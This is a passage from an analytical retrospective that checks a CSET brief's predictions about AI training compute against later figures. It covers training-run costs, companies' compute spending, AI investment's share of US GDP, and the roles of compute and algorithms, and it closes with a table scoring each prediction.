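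Two checks give similar results. Grok 4's training compute would cost $2.6 billion at the CSET brief's price. If a dollar bought 49 percent more computing each year from the start of 2023, the same compute would cost about $1 billion by mid-2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, about half of it on research and development. If experiments again took most of the research and development money, less than $4 billion was left for all of the year's final training runs.

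| Quantity | Latest figures | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single training run | roughly $1–4 billion | Final training of one model |
| OpenAI's yearly compute bill | $16 billion in 2025, $50 billion planned for 2026 | Training, experiments and inference |
| Anthropic's yearly compute bill | close to $40 billion, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | The same |
| Cloud companies' capital spending | $777 billion in 2026 | Buildings, chips and power equipment for many users, which last for years |

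AI companies' compute bills also overlap with capital spending. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so their payments help cover what Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others spent on datacentres. Adding the two together would count the cost of some chips twice.

Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of one model's final training run, so only the first row is directly comparable with their benchmarks. By that measure, the largest run may have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion), but probably not as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion). Their judgement that nobody would soon spend that much on one model has held for almost five years.

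The National Ignition Facility may be a poor benchmark for the cost of a training run. Its $3.5 billion bought a laboratory that scientists use for many experiments, and a training run is more like one of those experiments. A datacentre is a better counterpart to the laboratory. One campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, ten times as much as the facility. Companies were therefore willing to pay well above Lohn and Musser's lower benchmarks for equipment that trains models, as long as they could also use it for other things.

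Apollo's corrected peak of $82 billion is one year's spending on the whole programme, so it can reasonably be compared with a company's yearly compute spending. OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 is about 60 percent of that peak. Unlike Apollo, which had no customers, OpenAI spends much of its money on answering questions for around a billion users.

### AI investment as a share of the US economy

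Estimates of the industry's share of US GDP range from under 1 percent to more than 3 percent, mostly because they count different things.

The low figure comes from Juniewicz (2026), *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, an Epoch AI analysis based mainly on official statistics. It puts AI datacentres, computers and networking equipment in the United States at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure came to 1.5 percent, up from an average of 0.7 percent between 2015 and 2022.

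To separate AI from other uses, Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in business spending on computers and attributed everything above it to AI. This could overestimate AI spending if companies bought more computers for other reasons, or underestimate it if they cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI. Epoch AI took figures for datacentre construction spending from the Census Bureau. It had to estimate spending on networking equipment itself, starting from the sales and market share of one manufacturer, Arista.

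Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, used third-quarter figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP. Business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and datacentre buildings was 2.5 percent of GDP, up from a steady 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is the best available measure of the boom's size within the United States, although it rests on the assumption that the share would otherwise have stayed the same.

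The 3 percent figure that Epoch AI gave in May divides worldwide spending by the GDP of the United States alone. The cloud companies' budgets also include spending in other countries. These companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), an annual rate of $624 billion. If 70 percent of that went to projects in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes for networking equipment, the American part was about 1.4 percent of GDP. This is close to Juniewicz's 1.5 percent for all computing infrastructure.

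*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives a higher estimate for the coming years. If developers complete 183 gigawatts of American datacentres by 2032 and have more under construction, they will need to invest $10.3 trillion from 2025 on, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the investment in America's canals, railways, electricity grid or motorways. The projection is based on announced and expected projects, which companies can cancel.

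The CSET brief's claim about GDP concerned the price of one model, so none of these percentages can be used to test it. If the largest run costs $4 billion, that is about 0.01 percent of US GDP.

The brief's concern about the cost of a single training run now applies to the whole industry's spending. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that in 2026 the capital spending of the five biggest spenders is on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. These companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has said that current revenue can't justify the spending, which he described as a bet on AI that improves itself. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* also reports that he warned of a possible "air pocket".

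Financial analysts expect spending to level off. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each of the following three years. With a flat budget, the computing that companies buy each year would grow only as fast as chips improve, recently 1.49-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold now. If the forecast is right, something like the slowdown that Lohn and Musser predicted would begin in 2028.

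### Whether compute still drives progress

Lohn and Musser's advice depended on a shift from compute to algorithms. Most of the evidence so far is against such a shift at the frontier.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the growth of compute from improvements in method. Over its sample period, frontier training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold (12.3 doublings), while algorithms shared across the field made each unit of compute 7.5 times as effective (2.9 doublings). Shared algorithms therefore supplied about a fifth of the total doublings, the same share as in the brief's AlexNet comparison.

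The paper's results for smaller models are very different. The compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000, and some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same level. Skill and ingenuity matter a great deal for reducing the compute needed for a given capability, but they have mattered less for setting records.

Google DeepMind gives a similar account of its own progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had taken over parts of the work. Gemini 4 Argon still scored above the trend on the company's internal index. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and to organisational investment.

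This evidence is useful because it comes from people who know what went into the model, but it is an explanation, not an experiment. "Organisational investment" could also include hiring and better teamwork, which would support the brief's emphasis on talent. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave a different emphasis in late November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

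However, reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, even though xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, Transformer reports. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. The faster rise in capabilities since the first reasoning models also began with a new method rather than a sudden increase in training compute.

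Compute and algorithms may not be separate sources of progress, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the value of many new methods depends on the scale at which developers use them. Two changes could explain most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the adoption of the Chinchilla rule. Both save a larger proportion of compute as models grow. Someone who measured progress year by year would credit new ideas, even though much of the gain came from using the same two ideas with more compute.

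If that is right, a slowdown in compute would also slow some of the gains from algorithms, and researchers would have less computing for the experiments that help them find new algorithms. Both effects would weaken the plan Lohn and Musser proposed for such a slowdown. The evidence is partly extrapolated from smaller models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Predictions and outcomes

The table's last column gives the confidence in each verdict. Confidence is lower where the verdict depends on unpublished figures or on which definition is used.

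| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The 3.4-month doubling would end within two to three years at the latest | Correct, but it had probably ended around 2018 | Very high |
| The growth of training compute would slow | Wrong by comparison with real models, whose growth sped up to four- to sixfold a year | Fairly high; data are thin after early 2025 |
| Nobody would soon spend as much on one model as on the Higgs search ($13.25 billion) | Correct so far for a final training run, at roughly $1–4 billion | Fairly high |
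| Chip supply would stop the trend by the end of 2025 at the latest | Correct for the trend line; real growth continued despite shortages and higher prices | High |
| Traffic between processors would be a main obstacle to larger models | Mostly wrong so far; developers now use more than 100,000 chips together | High |
| Progress would depend less on compute and more on algorithms | Mostly wrong at the frontier, largely right for making existing capabilities cheaper | Moderate |
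| Companies were growing reluctant to spend more (Lohn, 2023) | Wrong for total spending, partly right for the size of individual models until late 2025 | High for spending, low for model size |
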